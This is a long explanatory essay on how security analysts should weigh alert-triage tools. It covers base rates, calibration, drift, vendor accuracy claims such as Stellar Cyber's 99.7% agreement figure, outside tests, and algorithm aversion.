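Low precision also matters less when alerts are combined. Suppose a second tool flags the same record and is also 900 times likelier to flag an attack than a benign record. If its errors are unrelated to the first tool's, the odds of an attack rise from 18 to 1,000 to about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees seem to reason this way. They had little respect for a single tool's alerts and much more for SIEM alarms that combine several sources. Their own teams had often written these alarms. Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts distinguished all three successful attacks they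 could examine this way, but three is a very small sample, and the researchers chose to display the measures that separated the attacks best.

However, different tools' errors are often related. A penetration test sets off many kinds of alert at once, and a backup job can trigger every tool that monitors the server. If the second tool flags 90% of the real attacks in the first tool's queue but also 30% of the false alarms, its likelihood ratio on that queue is only 3. When both tools flag an event, the chance of an attack is then about 5%, compared with 94% if their errors were unrelated. An analyst therefore needs to check whether one harmless cause could have set off both tools before treating their agreement as confirmation.

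## When a confidence score stops meaning what it says

An analyst can estimate from a tool's record how often its alerts are real, but many detectors also attach a probability to each alert, which appears to be the p that the investigation rule needs. One researcher whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said that security people get nervous about a verdict with 72% confidence, because "you want to be right or you want to be wrong". A 72% score would still be very useful if 72 of every 100 such items were malicious. Often the true share is different, either because the vendor fitted the scores to data unlike the analyst's or because the data have changed since.

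### Calibration and ranking

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the share of items that turn out to be malicious. To check this, researchers take items whose true labels they know, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share of the group that was malicious. Here are hypothetical results for 1,000 files.

| Score band | Files | Average score | Share malicious | Gap in points |
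| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 700 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 20–80% | 200 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 60% | 30 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score in each score band on the horizontal axis and the share of its detections that were malicious on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, but this detector's points lie below it, so its scores are too high, especially in the top band.

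The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of files in each band. Here it is (700 × 1 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 30) / 1,000, or 5.7 points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, points out that the result depends on where the researcher draws the bands.

A worse problem is that the ECE can hide large errors when attacks are rare. Suppose 99,900 of 100,000 items are benign and score close to zero, while the other 100 score 90% but only 30 of them are malicious. The ECE is then 0.06 points, which looks excellent, but the analyst sees only the 100 items whose scores are 60 points too high.

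Calibration is also separate from ranking, which is how well the scores put attacks above benign items. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If 2% of a tool's alerts are real and the tool scores every alert 2%, it is calibrated, but its scores don't help an analyst decide which alert to open first. If someone halves all the scores of a calibrated detector, the ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are wrong.

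### How 90% becomes 0.9%

Calibration on a vendor's data doesn't carry over to a customer with a different mix of attacks and benign items. Suppose a vendor trains and calibrates a malware detector on files that are half malware, and the detector scores a file at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds were 1 to 1 beforehand, so the file's features are 9 times as likely in malware as in benign files. If a company runs the detector on files of which 1 in 1,000 is malware, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same features multiply them by 9, giving 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

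The general correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of malware at the site / odds of malware in the calibration data)

The table applies it to a detector calibrated on half malware.

| Stated score | If 1 in 10 is malware | If 1 in 1,000 is malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |

The correction assumes that malware and benign files each look the same at the site as in the vendor's data, and that only the proportion of malware differs. The analyst also needs to know the vendor's proportion and whether the vendor has already corrected the scores, because correcting them twice would lead the analyst to dismiss real attacks. If the vendor won't provide this information, the analyst can count how many recent items with similar scores turned out to be malicious.

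Correcting the scores multiplies all the odds by the same number, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged but can change which alert an analyst should open first when the possible losses differ. Take an alert with a score of 50% on a server where investigating a real attack would save $100,000, and an alert with a score of 99% on a laptop where it would save $4,000. Using the stated scores, the expected savings are $50,000 for the server alert and $3,960 for the laptop alert. At a site where 1 item in 1,000 is malicious, the corrected values are $100 and about $360, so the analyst should open the laptop alert first.

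### Whether better scores would change what analysts do

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, claim that triage errors would fall greatly if analysts saw calibrated scores along with a recommendation that weighs missed attacks against false alarms. They tested no human analysts, only rules that escalate an alert when its score is above a threshold, applied to a public dataset of network traffic. One rule escalates at an uncalibrated score of 50%, and another, meant to represent an analyst who trusts confidence scores too much, escalates only at 70%. The rule for the proposed interface escalates at a calibrated score of 9.1%, a threshold derived by treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. It also escalates alerts that score close to 50%.

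With one of the two detectors, missed attacks fell from 23,693 under the 50% rule to 2,286 under the proposed interface, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396, and the total cost fell by more than 80%. But the simulation never applied the 9.1% threshold to uncalibrated scores, so much of the gain may come from escalating more alerts rather than from better probabilities. It also assumes that analysts follow the recommendation, which is in doubt. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-participant study that would test this, but they had not run it.

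### Confidence that language models state

The confidence score that a language-model triage tool prints may not come from a probability calculation at all. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage model that the security company CrowdStrike trained on 388,336 alerts from Windows machines, labeled by its analysts. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning has usually stated the conclusion already, so the model assigns a probability close to 100% to the verdict word whether the verdict is right or wrong.

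The researchers therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. An untrained model's scores in this role clustered around 73%, so no threshold could pick out the verdicts that were safe to act on.

The small triage models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gave every alert a 90% confidence score because every example in their training data had that score. A safeguard that let the models close alerts only at 90% confidence or above therefore blocked nothing. General-purpose models vary their scores, but a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that they are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An analyst who reads "90% confident" in a triage summary has good reason to disregard the number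 until someone has checked the model's scores against outcomes.

### What changes after calibration

Even a carefully calibrated score can go out of date through drift, which is change over time in attacks, in benign activity or in the relation between them. Khanna and colleagues trained a model on eight weeks of alerts, set its thresholds on the next two weeks, and tested it on the week after that. Analysts had said they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were benign. The threshold met that target on the two weeks used to set it, but in the test week only 90.8% of the alerts it would have closed were benign. Real threats made up 9.2% of those alerts instead of 2%, so a $25 check on a closed alert would pay for itself if catching a real threat prevented a loss of about $270, rather than $1,250. The threshold for prioritizing malicious alerts was almost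 as accurate in the test week, at 98.9% correct compared with 99.0% before.

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose their models rather than from drift. They kept the versions that did best on the two earlier weeks, and versions chosen that way usually do a little worse on new data. But a simpler model tested for comparison also became less reliable on benign verdicts at a looser threshold (95.7% to 89.2%) and more reliable on malicious ones (85.0% to 89.7%). That is what one would expect if the test week had a larger share of real threats.

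Attackers also change their methods, partly in response to the detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify them until nothing detects them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* trained a detector on three months of Windows files and tested it on files from the next eleven months. Over those eleven months, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these files, compared with 97% to 99% of files from known families.

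The scores still ranked files well, with an AUC that never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold became unreliable. It was supposed to flag 0.1% of benign files, but in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. An analyst who opened everything above the threshold would have had up to six times as many false alarms as expected, though one who worked down from the highest score would have noticed little difference.

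New benign software can make confidence scores even less reliable. The same study trained a neural network on the raw bytes of Windows programs, then tested it on harmless programs built with tools absent from the training data. The network gave 18% of them a score above 99.9%. The AUC fell to 0.958, which still sounds respectable, but the network caught no malware when the threshold was set high enough to flag only 1% of benign files. It had apparently learned to recognize the tools that built a program instead of signs of malice. A model that used features of the file's structure still caught 99% of malware at a much stricter threshold.

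A detector can also get worse when the network around it changes. In the study's simulated company, a program that nobody had run before was a useful warning sign until the company began installing 300 new harmless programs a day. The system gives less weight to signals that fire often, so the share of attacks it caught that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. A slow rise in new software would therefore be harder to notice than an overnight one.

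### Testing on shuffled dates

Drift also affects how researchers should test a detector. The best-known demonstration is *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which tested two published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It first followed the common practice of the time, splitting the apps into ten parts regardless of date, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part had served as the test. It then trained the same classifiers on apps from 2014 only and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

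The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either is low. With shuffled dates, the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When all the training apps predated the test apps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, so shuffling usually puts relatives of some test apps in the training data, often newer ones that a deployed detector could not have seen.

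When the first classifier was trained on data that were 90% malware, it scored 0.94 on later apps with the same mix but 0.45 when only 10% of the later apps were malware. A deep learning model did best over the two years, but the first classifier did better in the first few months, so a buyer who retrained often might reasonably choose the first classifier.

These results do not measure calibration. The F1 score depends on both the ranking and the threshold, so it can fall because either one got worse. How realistic the test is also depends on its assumptions. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) says that 10% may no longer be the right share of malware, and recommends testing over several successive periods because the result from a single split by date can be due to luck.

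### Whether the ranking survives drift

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) examines whether a classifier's confidence still separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes as time passes. Ranking verdicts by confidence is different from ranking files from benign to malicious, but it matters to an analyst who must decide which verdicts to re-check. The study tested ten Android malware classifiers, some with more than one way of scoring confidence, on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month the researchers retrained the classifiers with correct labels for 400 new apps.

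All the classifiers got worse, losing between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on average. In 13 of the 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score, the scores also became worse at picking out mistakes. In one combination, the chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a correct one fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, which is worse than chance. The classifier with the highest F1 was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, compared with about 8% of its verdicts overall. No combination placed more than a third of a month's mistakes among its 400 least confident verdicts.

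On three older datasets, however, the classifiers' F1 mostly stayed flat, fell slowly or even rose. That may be because the older datasets drift less, and *TESSERACT* shows that a dataset's design can hide drift. Still, a good F1 didn't guarantee good confidence scores. On one of the older datasets, a classifier's F1 rose month after month while its confidence scores became worse than chance at identifying its mistakes.

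Whether drift justifies distrusting the ranking depends on what has changed. If only the share of attacks has changed, the ranking is as good as before and the analyst should keep using it. If new malware families appear, the ranking probably stays useful, but some new attacks will rank too low for analysts to reach. Unfamiliar benign software can fill the top of the list with harmless alerts, which an analyst would quickly notice. AUC is little help because it averages over the whole list, and analysts only reach the top.

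### Repairs and the labels they need

The easiest fix is recalibration, which adjusts a detector's scores using recent items with known labels. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of each score's odds by one positive number, chosen to make confidence match the outcomes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) applied it to two detectors of prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a language model). The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 1.1 points to about 0.5. But the detectors still flagged 38% and 47% of a set of harmless inputs chosen to be difficult, because temperature scaling can't move a score across 50%.

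Recalibration also needs labels from after the change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recalibrated satellite-image classifiers on clear images and tested them on cloudy ones. For one model, the ECE was 40.0 points without recalibration and 40.3 with it. This evidence comes from outside security, but *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found much the same in Bitcoin fraud detection, where recalibration changed the ECE by less than 0.2 points.

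Retraining is more thorough, and in the eleven-month test on Windows files, doing it monthly kept the detector catching 96% to 99.5% of malware. But Herzog and colleagues' classifiers declined despite monthly retraining, and *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, also found that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes retraining on a schedule from retraining when a monitor detects drift. Scheduled retraining wastes effort when there is little drift, but relying on a monitor risks missing a change.

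Both repairs depend on timely, correct labels. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. In a SOC, labels come from investigations, and Khanna and colleagues estimate that reviewing one alert takes about an hour. A team that ignores a tool's alerts also stops producing the labels that would show whether the tool has improved.

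Monitoring needs fewer labels than retraining. Suppose only 2% of the alerts a tool closes are supposed to be real, and the team reopens 100 of them each week, chosen at random. If the 2% figure is right, six or more will be real in only about 1.5% of weeks. If the true share has risen to the 9.2% that Khanna and colleagues found, six or more will be real in about 91% of weeks. The team would almost certainly notice the problem within two weeks, but at an hour per alert the checks would take up most of the working time of two or three analysts. The team could instead count how many items score above the threshold each week, which requires no labels. A jump in the count means something has changed, but the count alone can't distinguish an attack from a software update.

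A detector can also withhold verdicts on unfamiliar files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) names Transcend and its successor Transcendent as the basis for this approach. As Herzog and colleagues describe it, Transcendent compares each new file with labeled examples of the class the detector assigned it. If only 3 of 100 known malware files fit the malware class at least as poorly as the new file does, a "malicious" verdict has a credibility of 3%. When credibility is below a threshold set in advance for that class, the system gives no verdict and passes the file to a person.

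In Herzog and colleagues' tests, rejecting files by credibility raised F1 on the remaining files by 6 to 7 points, although they chose the thresholds by a different method that needs no labels. But with nine of the 16 confidence scores, rejecting uncertain files lowered F1 because it removed correct detections faster than mistakes. Transcendent's F1 still fell about as fast as that of the classifiers it was built on, and its ability to flag mistakes faded faster. Rejection also creates work for analysts. The researchers aimed to send them about 12% of apps, but with one confidence score they sent almost 24%.

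### How much of a discount drift justifies

An analyst who can't see when a tool was last calibrated, or how its recent verdicts turned out, should discount its scores somewhat. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a 90% score is still accurate and a 40% chance that it is stale and such alerts are now real only 20% of the time. The analyst should then treat the alert as having a 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%, chance of being real. At $25 a check, investigating pays if catching a real threat would save more than about $40, compared with $28 at the stated score. The doubt hardly affects whether to investigate the alert, but it matters far more when deciding whether to disconnect a server without investigating.

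For benign verdicts, the same doubt is a reason to do more checking. If there is a 60% chance that 2% of the alerts a tool closes are real and a 40% chance that the share has risen to 9.2%, the average is about 4.9%. Checking a closed alert is then worthwhile if missing a real one would cost more than roughly $510, instead of $1,250. Drift is therefore a weak reason to ignore a detector's alerts, but a much better reason to supervise a tool that closes them.

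Analysts have no reason to discount scores in general when the tool shows its recent record. An analyst who sees that 12 of the last 50 alerts with a given score were real should put the chance that the next one is real at about 24%, whether the score is higher or lower and whenever the vendor last trained the model.

Drift is also not a reason to prefer rules, because rules go out of date too. One manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues guessed that even his best people's signatures lasted 30 to 90 days, while a model would last at least 90 days and perhaps six months. He said that keeping rules current takes an "army of analysts". That is one person's guess, but in a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, rules tuned to one set of attack types also caught 85% of those attacks but only 22% of attacks from ten types that the author added later.

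Rules are easier to repair than models. An engineer in the interviews said that a person can fix a rule by adding a clause, whereas a model needs many examples of the problem and another round of training. An outdated rule also shows which condition an event met, while an outdated model may still give 90% confidence to alerts that are now mostly false. But rules that no longer match current attacks raise no alert for them, and an analyst who trusts rules because their alerts are easy to understand may not notice the missed attacks.

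## How much a vendor's accuracy claim is worth as evidence

A team choosing between rules and a learned detector usually has no record of how the new product performs on its own network, so it starts with the vendor's claims. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) describes one organization in this position. Rather than trust claims and market reports that might be skewed, it asked researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, to test the products.

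A vendor profits if buyers believe its accuracy claim. The claim may still be true, but a buyer has to ask how likely the vendor would be to say the same thing about a poor product.

### What a claim adds to a buyer's belief

The likelihood ratio applies to vendors' claims as it does to alerts. Suppose a buyer thinks that 30% of the triage tools on the market would work well on their network. The table uses invented probabilities to show how four pieces of evidence should change that belief.

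| Evidence | Chance if the tool is good | Chance if the tool is poor | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor claims 99% accuracy, and nobody can check | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Vendor makes the same claim before a trial that will check it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Tool passes a demanding outside test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| Vendor publishes no error counts | 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 21% |

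A vendor's claim that its tool is accurate is almost no evidence that the tool is good, because most vendors of poor tools would make the same claim. The claim is stronger evidence if the buyer is about to run a trial, because a vendor with a poor tool then risks embarrassment.

An outside tester has less reason than the vendor to overrate a product, but an easy test is no more informative than an unchecked claim. In a later revision of their paper, Bridges and colleagues note that AV-TEST, a company that rates security products, gave 17 of 20 detectors full marks for protection in April 2022 and the other three 5.5 out of 6. When every product scores that well, a high score doesn't help anyone choose between them.

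### What 99.7% agreement leaves out

In August 2026 Stellar Cyber, which sells software for SOCs, announced results from customer trials of a triage tool that uses a language model. The trials covered 138,475 alerts over 124 days, and the tool reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. If analysts judged every alert, they disagreed with the tool on about 415.

The real number may be much smaller. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026), the tool closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives, which was 64% of all its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. If 8,047 is 64%, there were only about 12,570 verdicts, and 0.3% of those is about 38. The company's release instead applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts, which would mean roughly 88,600 closures. The figures may differ because the tool judged only some of the alerts. By default, the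 software analyzes only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, according to the product's documentation, Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, though the trials may have used other settings.

The release also states in a heading that 15% of true positives were escalated, which would mean the tool failed to escalate 85% of real threats. The text below gives the figure as 15% of alerts, so the heading is almost certainly a mistake, but it shows how much the meaning of a percentage depends on its denominator.

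If the analysts and the model disagreed 38 times and the analysts were always right, each disagreement could be either a false alarm or an attack the model missed. The table assumes that a needless check costs $25 and a missed attack $10,000.

| | All 38 are false alarms | All 38 are missed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts the tool escalated | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 1,837 | 1,875 |
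| Real attacks the tool did not escalate | 0 | 38 |
| Cost of the errors | $950 | $380,000 |

Agreement is 99.7% in both columns, but the errors cost 400 times as much in the second.

In the second column, the tool would have escalated 98% of the real alerts, but it may have caught a smaller share of the serious attacks. Stellar Cyber's documentation defines a true positive as malicious or policy-violating activity, so the 1,875 true positives could include many minor violations. If only 60 of them were serious intrusions and all 38 missed attacks were serious too, the tool would have caught 61% of the serious ones.

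Agreement can also be high simply because most alerts are benign. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with 30 attacks, software that closed everything would agree with a perfect analyst 99.7% of the time and catch no attacks. Software that caught 20 of the attacks and raised 20 false alarms would also score 99.7%. Stellar Cyber's tool escalated 15% of what it judged, so it did not close everything, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show that.

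Agreement also differs from accuracy because the analyst can be wrong. If the tool and the analyst both dismiss an attack, that counts as agreement. This is more likely when the analyst sees the tool's verdict first. According to the product's documentation, an analyst who opens an alert sees the verdict, a written summary and the supporting findings, and can then confirm or override the verdict. The release does not specify whether the trial counted a verdict that nobody overrode as agreement. If it did, a team too busy to review any alerts would be recorded as agreeing with the tool 100% of the time.

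The significance of 99.7% agreement also depends on the verdict categories. The documented product has four: true positive, benign true positive, false positive and inconclusive. Security staff often disagree about whether an alert is a false positive or a benign true positive, so 99.7% agreement across all four categories would be more remarkable than the same agreement on whether to escalate.

Stellar Cyber calls the study independent but does not say who carried it out. *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, Help Net Security's reprint of the release, says the figures come from end-of-trial reports that customers submitted. Help Net Security's own article says customers received those reports, so it is unclear who counted the disagreements.

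A reader who wanted to judge the tool would need these counts:

- how many of the 138,475 alerts got a verdict, and how the tool or the customer chose them
- for each kind of verdict, how many analysts confirmed, how many they changed and how many they never opened
- how many closed alerts later turned out to be attacks, broken down by severity
- how often the tool matched analysts who had not seen its verdict

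Analysts need not review every alert to estimate the last count. If they reviewed 300 of the 8,047 closed alerts without seeing the tool's verdict and found no attacks, they could say with 95% confidence that the tool had closed fewer than about 80 attacks. This would be more useful to a buyer than the 99.7% figure, though it is a weaker claim.

### Other figures that are true and hard to use

The way a vendor expresses a gain can change how large it looks. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber advances agentic AI for SOC to reduce noise* (March 2026) reports that early users of Stellar Cyber's new features cut triage time by 60–80%. In the August trials, analysts saved 19 minutes of each hour, or 32%. Both can be true if triage takes 24 to 32 minutes of the hour. But a buyer who applied the 60–80% to the whole working day would expect about twice the saving that the trials found.

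The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, announced a study in which analysts who used AI were 22% more accurate and 45% faster than those who didn't in one scenario, and 29% more accurate and 61% faster in another. Comparing people with and without the tool is closer to what a buyer needs. But if the unaided analysts were right 60% of the time, "22% greater accuracy" could mean 73%, if the gain is relative, or 82%, if it is in percentage points. The announcement also quotes the founder of Dropzone AI, a vendor of such tools, praising the result.

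Elastic (2026), a software company, reports that AI verdicts in its own SOC are 92% correct, up from 60% before it improved the information the AI receives. The 8% error rate is about 27 times the 0.3% disagreement rate that Stellar Cyber reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the SOCs have different alerts and may count errors differently. Elastic grades the AI's verdict against the one the analyst chose when closing the case. Its analysts now clear most alerts with one click in Slack, so the AI may influence the verdicts used to grade it. Disclosing the 60% figure makes Elastic's report more believable, although a low starting point also makes the improvement look bigger.

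CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* gives more detailed figures, with separate results for false alarms and real threats. At its high-confidence setting, the model identified 64.8% of the false alarms and 53.0% of the real threats in a held-out test set. At those rates, about a third of false alarms and nearly half of real threats would still need the usual triage. The reported precision at this setting was 98% for false alarms and 99% for real threats. If this is the same model as in Khanna and colleagues' paper, the 98% precision did not last into the following week.

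### Researchers overstate accuracy too

Accuracy figures can be inflated even without a motive to sell. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper made at least three of the mistakes, at least in part. In 90% of the papers the data did not represent the real problem well, and in 73% the model was trained with information that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of their mistakes. Of the 135 authors contacted, 49 responded, and all agreed that their own paper might have made at least one.

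Arp and colleagues also measured how much such a mistake can matter. They trained a malware classifier on 10,000 benign Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It was 99.4% accurate and caught 96.4% of the malware. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell to 84.6%. The classifier had partly learned which store an app came from, since the web address of Google Play was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

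In another of their tests, a simple linear model found software vulnerabilities better than a published neural network on the same data. Neither test involved a commercial product, but a vendor can make the same mistakes in good faith. Even a buyer who thinks the vendor is honest needs to know how it chose the test data and what simpler method it compared the product with.

### What outside testers found

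Bridges and colleagues tested four market-leading malware detectors on a simulated network. Two ran on users' machines, one matching files against known signatures and the other using only machine learning. The other two used machine learning to inspect files crossing the network, one without running them and one by running them in an isolated environment. The test included 2,554 malicious and 982 benign files, and 403 of the malicious ones were new programs that the researchers had made.

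The researchers describe the tools' precision as near-perfect and their recall as alarmingly low. A reader can use the reported precision and recall to calculate how many benign files each tool flagged, and what its precision would be at the same error rates if only 1 file in 1,000 were malicious.

| Detector | Recall | Recall on new malware | Precision in the test | Benign files flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
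| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures, on the machine | 34% | 3.5% | 100% | 0 of 982 | at least about 10% |
| Machine learning, on the machine | 34% | 49% | 97% | 29 of 982 | 1.1% |
| Machine learning, network, files not run | 55% | 40% | 96% | 63 of 982 | 0.9% |
| Machine learning, network, files run | 54% | 55% | 99.5% | 7 of 982 | 7% |

Precision was high in the test partly because 72% of the files were malicious, so the results are weaker evidence against analysts' complaints about false positives than they seem. If only 1 file in 1,000 were malicious, most alerts from the machine-learning detectors would be false. The signature tool flagged no benign files, but the test included only 982 of them, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. Its precision at 1 malicious file in 1,000 could then be as low as 10%.

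But the calculation is probably too harsh on the learned tools. The researchers deliberately included harmless programs that an earlier detector had often mislabeled, and nearly all the false positives were 32-bit Windows programs. False-positive rates may be much lower on everyday files.

Even combined, the four tools missed 37% of the malware, including all 199 files that were valid as two file types at once. The machine-learning tool on users' machines detected only Windows programs. At least on these files, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult, missed malware was a larger weakness than false alarms. A team that complained only about false alarms would have overlooked it.

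The tools also ran without an internet connection, so the results don't cover products that query the vendor's cloud service. The vendors allowed publication only if the researchers kept them anonymous, so a buyer can learn from the study what kind of gap to look for, but not which of the four products to buy.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, tests vendors' products against imitations of known attackers. Bridges and colleagues report that two early rounds covered 21 products but only four attack scenarios, and that they tested whether a product detected an attack at any stage rather than how well it recognized malware. A product can do well on such a test by raising alerts about everything. Forrester, a research firm, analyzed the 2024 round and published a tool for estimating what it would cost to detect the attacks with each vendor's product. It also explained changes in the method, so comparisons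 between a vendor's 2024 result and an earlier one need care.

Tests of the software alone also leave out the analyst. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched six US Navy SOC analysts use two tools during 75-minute simulated attacks. One was a commercial malware detector, and the other, called Situ, flagged unusual network activity. On average, 28% of the analysts' conclusions with the malware detector and 57% with Situ were false alarms, meaning the analyst judged something harmless to be malicious. An accuracy figure for the software would not have shown this, because many of the mistakes came from analysts misunderstanding the anomaly scores.

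The malware detector reported 100% confidence in every score. One analyst asked why anyone should trust that figure, which was a reasonable question because it never changed. But the analysts' comments on whether they would use the two tools at work were overwhelmingly positive, so they could reject the figure and still want the tool.

Six people are too few to give reliable error rates, and a larger study might overturn this one's finding on whether experience is linked to performance. Three of the researchers had also helped develop Situ, so the study was not fully independent of that tool, although it reported the worse error rate for Situ.

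### Surveys from companies with a remedy to sell

Buyers seem to feel misled. Vectra AI (2026), which sells AI-based threat detection, surveyed 1,450 security practitioners, SOC leaders and other decision-makers. Techzine reports that 58% were frustrated by empty promises and products that need constant tuning, almost the same share as in 2024. In the same survey, 59% felt vendors flood them with meaningless alerts to avoid responsibility for breaches, and 51% said tools add to their workload.

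These figures are also testimony from a vendor. Techzine points out that Vectra had introduced an AI product to reduce alert fatigue, so the company gains if readers think their current tools are noisy. The 58% figure combines two complaints, and a customer may dislike constant tuning without thinking that anyone lied about accuracy.

According to Vectra AI, 67% of the same respondents said that AI tools had improved how they identify and respond to threats, 87% expected to use more AI, and 63% wanted AI agents to handle triage and investigations. These answers also suit Vectra, so they should be treated with the same caution. Taken together, though, they suggest that many practitioners distrust what vendors say but still find some of the products useful.

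### From an exaggerated claim to a worse product

If a vendor exaggerated a product's accuracy, a security team is justified in ignoring the advertised figure. People who argue for distrust often also conclude that the product is bad, but showing that requires comparing it with whatever the team would use instead.

Suppose the vendors of all four detectors in Bridges and colleagues' test had advertised a 99% detection rate. Every claim would have been false, but a buyer who rejected the learned detectors for that reason and kept the signature tool would have caught 3.5% of the new malware instead of 40–55%. Knowing that the vendors had exaggerated would not have helped the buyer tell which tool was better.

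The learned tools also did not always do better, since the one on users' machines had the same overall recall as the signature tool and more false alarms. In the cost simulation, the signature tool was the best choice under the standard assumptions, but the learned detectors saved more when the researchers assumed that new and disguised malware did more damage than familiar malware. Adding a network detector to either tool saved money. A buyer therefore needs to know which attacks would do the most damage, and no vendor's accuracy figure includes that information.

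A vendor's behavior can be evidence against its product. If vendors of good tools publish their error counts more often than vendors of poor ones, a missing count should lower the buyer's opinion of the tool. In the last row of the first table, belief falls modestly, from 30% to 21%. The buyer can often find out more by asking for the counts. A vendor that has them and refuses to share them gives the buyer more reason for doubt than one that never collected them.

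Discounting a claim should also change which closed alerts analysts recheck. If all 38 disagreements in Stellar Cyber's trials were attacks that the tool closed, about 0.5% of its closures were attacks, and a $25 recheck would be worthwhile only where catching an attack saves more than about $5,300. A team that doubts the 0.5% figure and assumes 2% until it has its own record should recheck wherever catching an attack saves more than $1,250. If a missed attack on a laptop would cost $3,000 and a recheck would prevent the loss, a team using 0.5% would accept the closure, while a team using 2% would open the alert.

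## Algorithm aversion and the cost of discarding good advice

A team that assumes its tool dismisses more real attacks than the vendor admits will reopen some alerts needlessly, which wastes a little time. Doubt does more harm when analysts overrule a tool that is right more often than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it is usually what critics mean when they call analysts' skepticism irrational.

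### What counts as algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, adds a condition about what the person knows. He defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. An override is therefore aversion only if all of these hold:

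- on cases of this kind, the algorithm's expected result is better than the person's, counting costly errors more heavily
- the person has good evidence of this
- the person goes with human judgment anyway

In the earlier 100-case example, an analyst who always relied on their own judgment got ten fewer cases right than one who accepted every verdict. Relying on their own judgment is algorithm aversion only if the analyst has seen a record showing that difference. An analyst who overrides a login alert after reading the employee's travel request knows something the detector doesn't, so the detector may not be the better judge of that login. An analyst using a new product whose vendor publishes no error counts has no such record. And an analyst who closes an adware alert because adware isn't worth the time may agree with the verdict.

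Counting overrides therefore can't measure aversion. A SOC that hides the tool's verdicts on a sample of alerts, as suggested earlier, could measure it by showing analysts how often they and the tool were right, then checking whether they keep overriding the tool on the kinds of alert where it did better. Psychologists have run a simplified version of this test in the laboratory.

### Watching a model make mistakes

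In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with two forecasting tasks. In one task, participants used admissions data to predict how well MBA students would do. In the other, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes.

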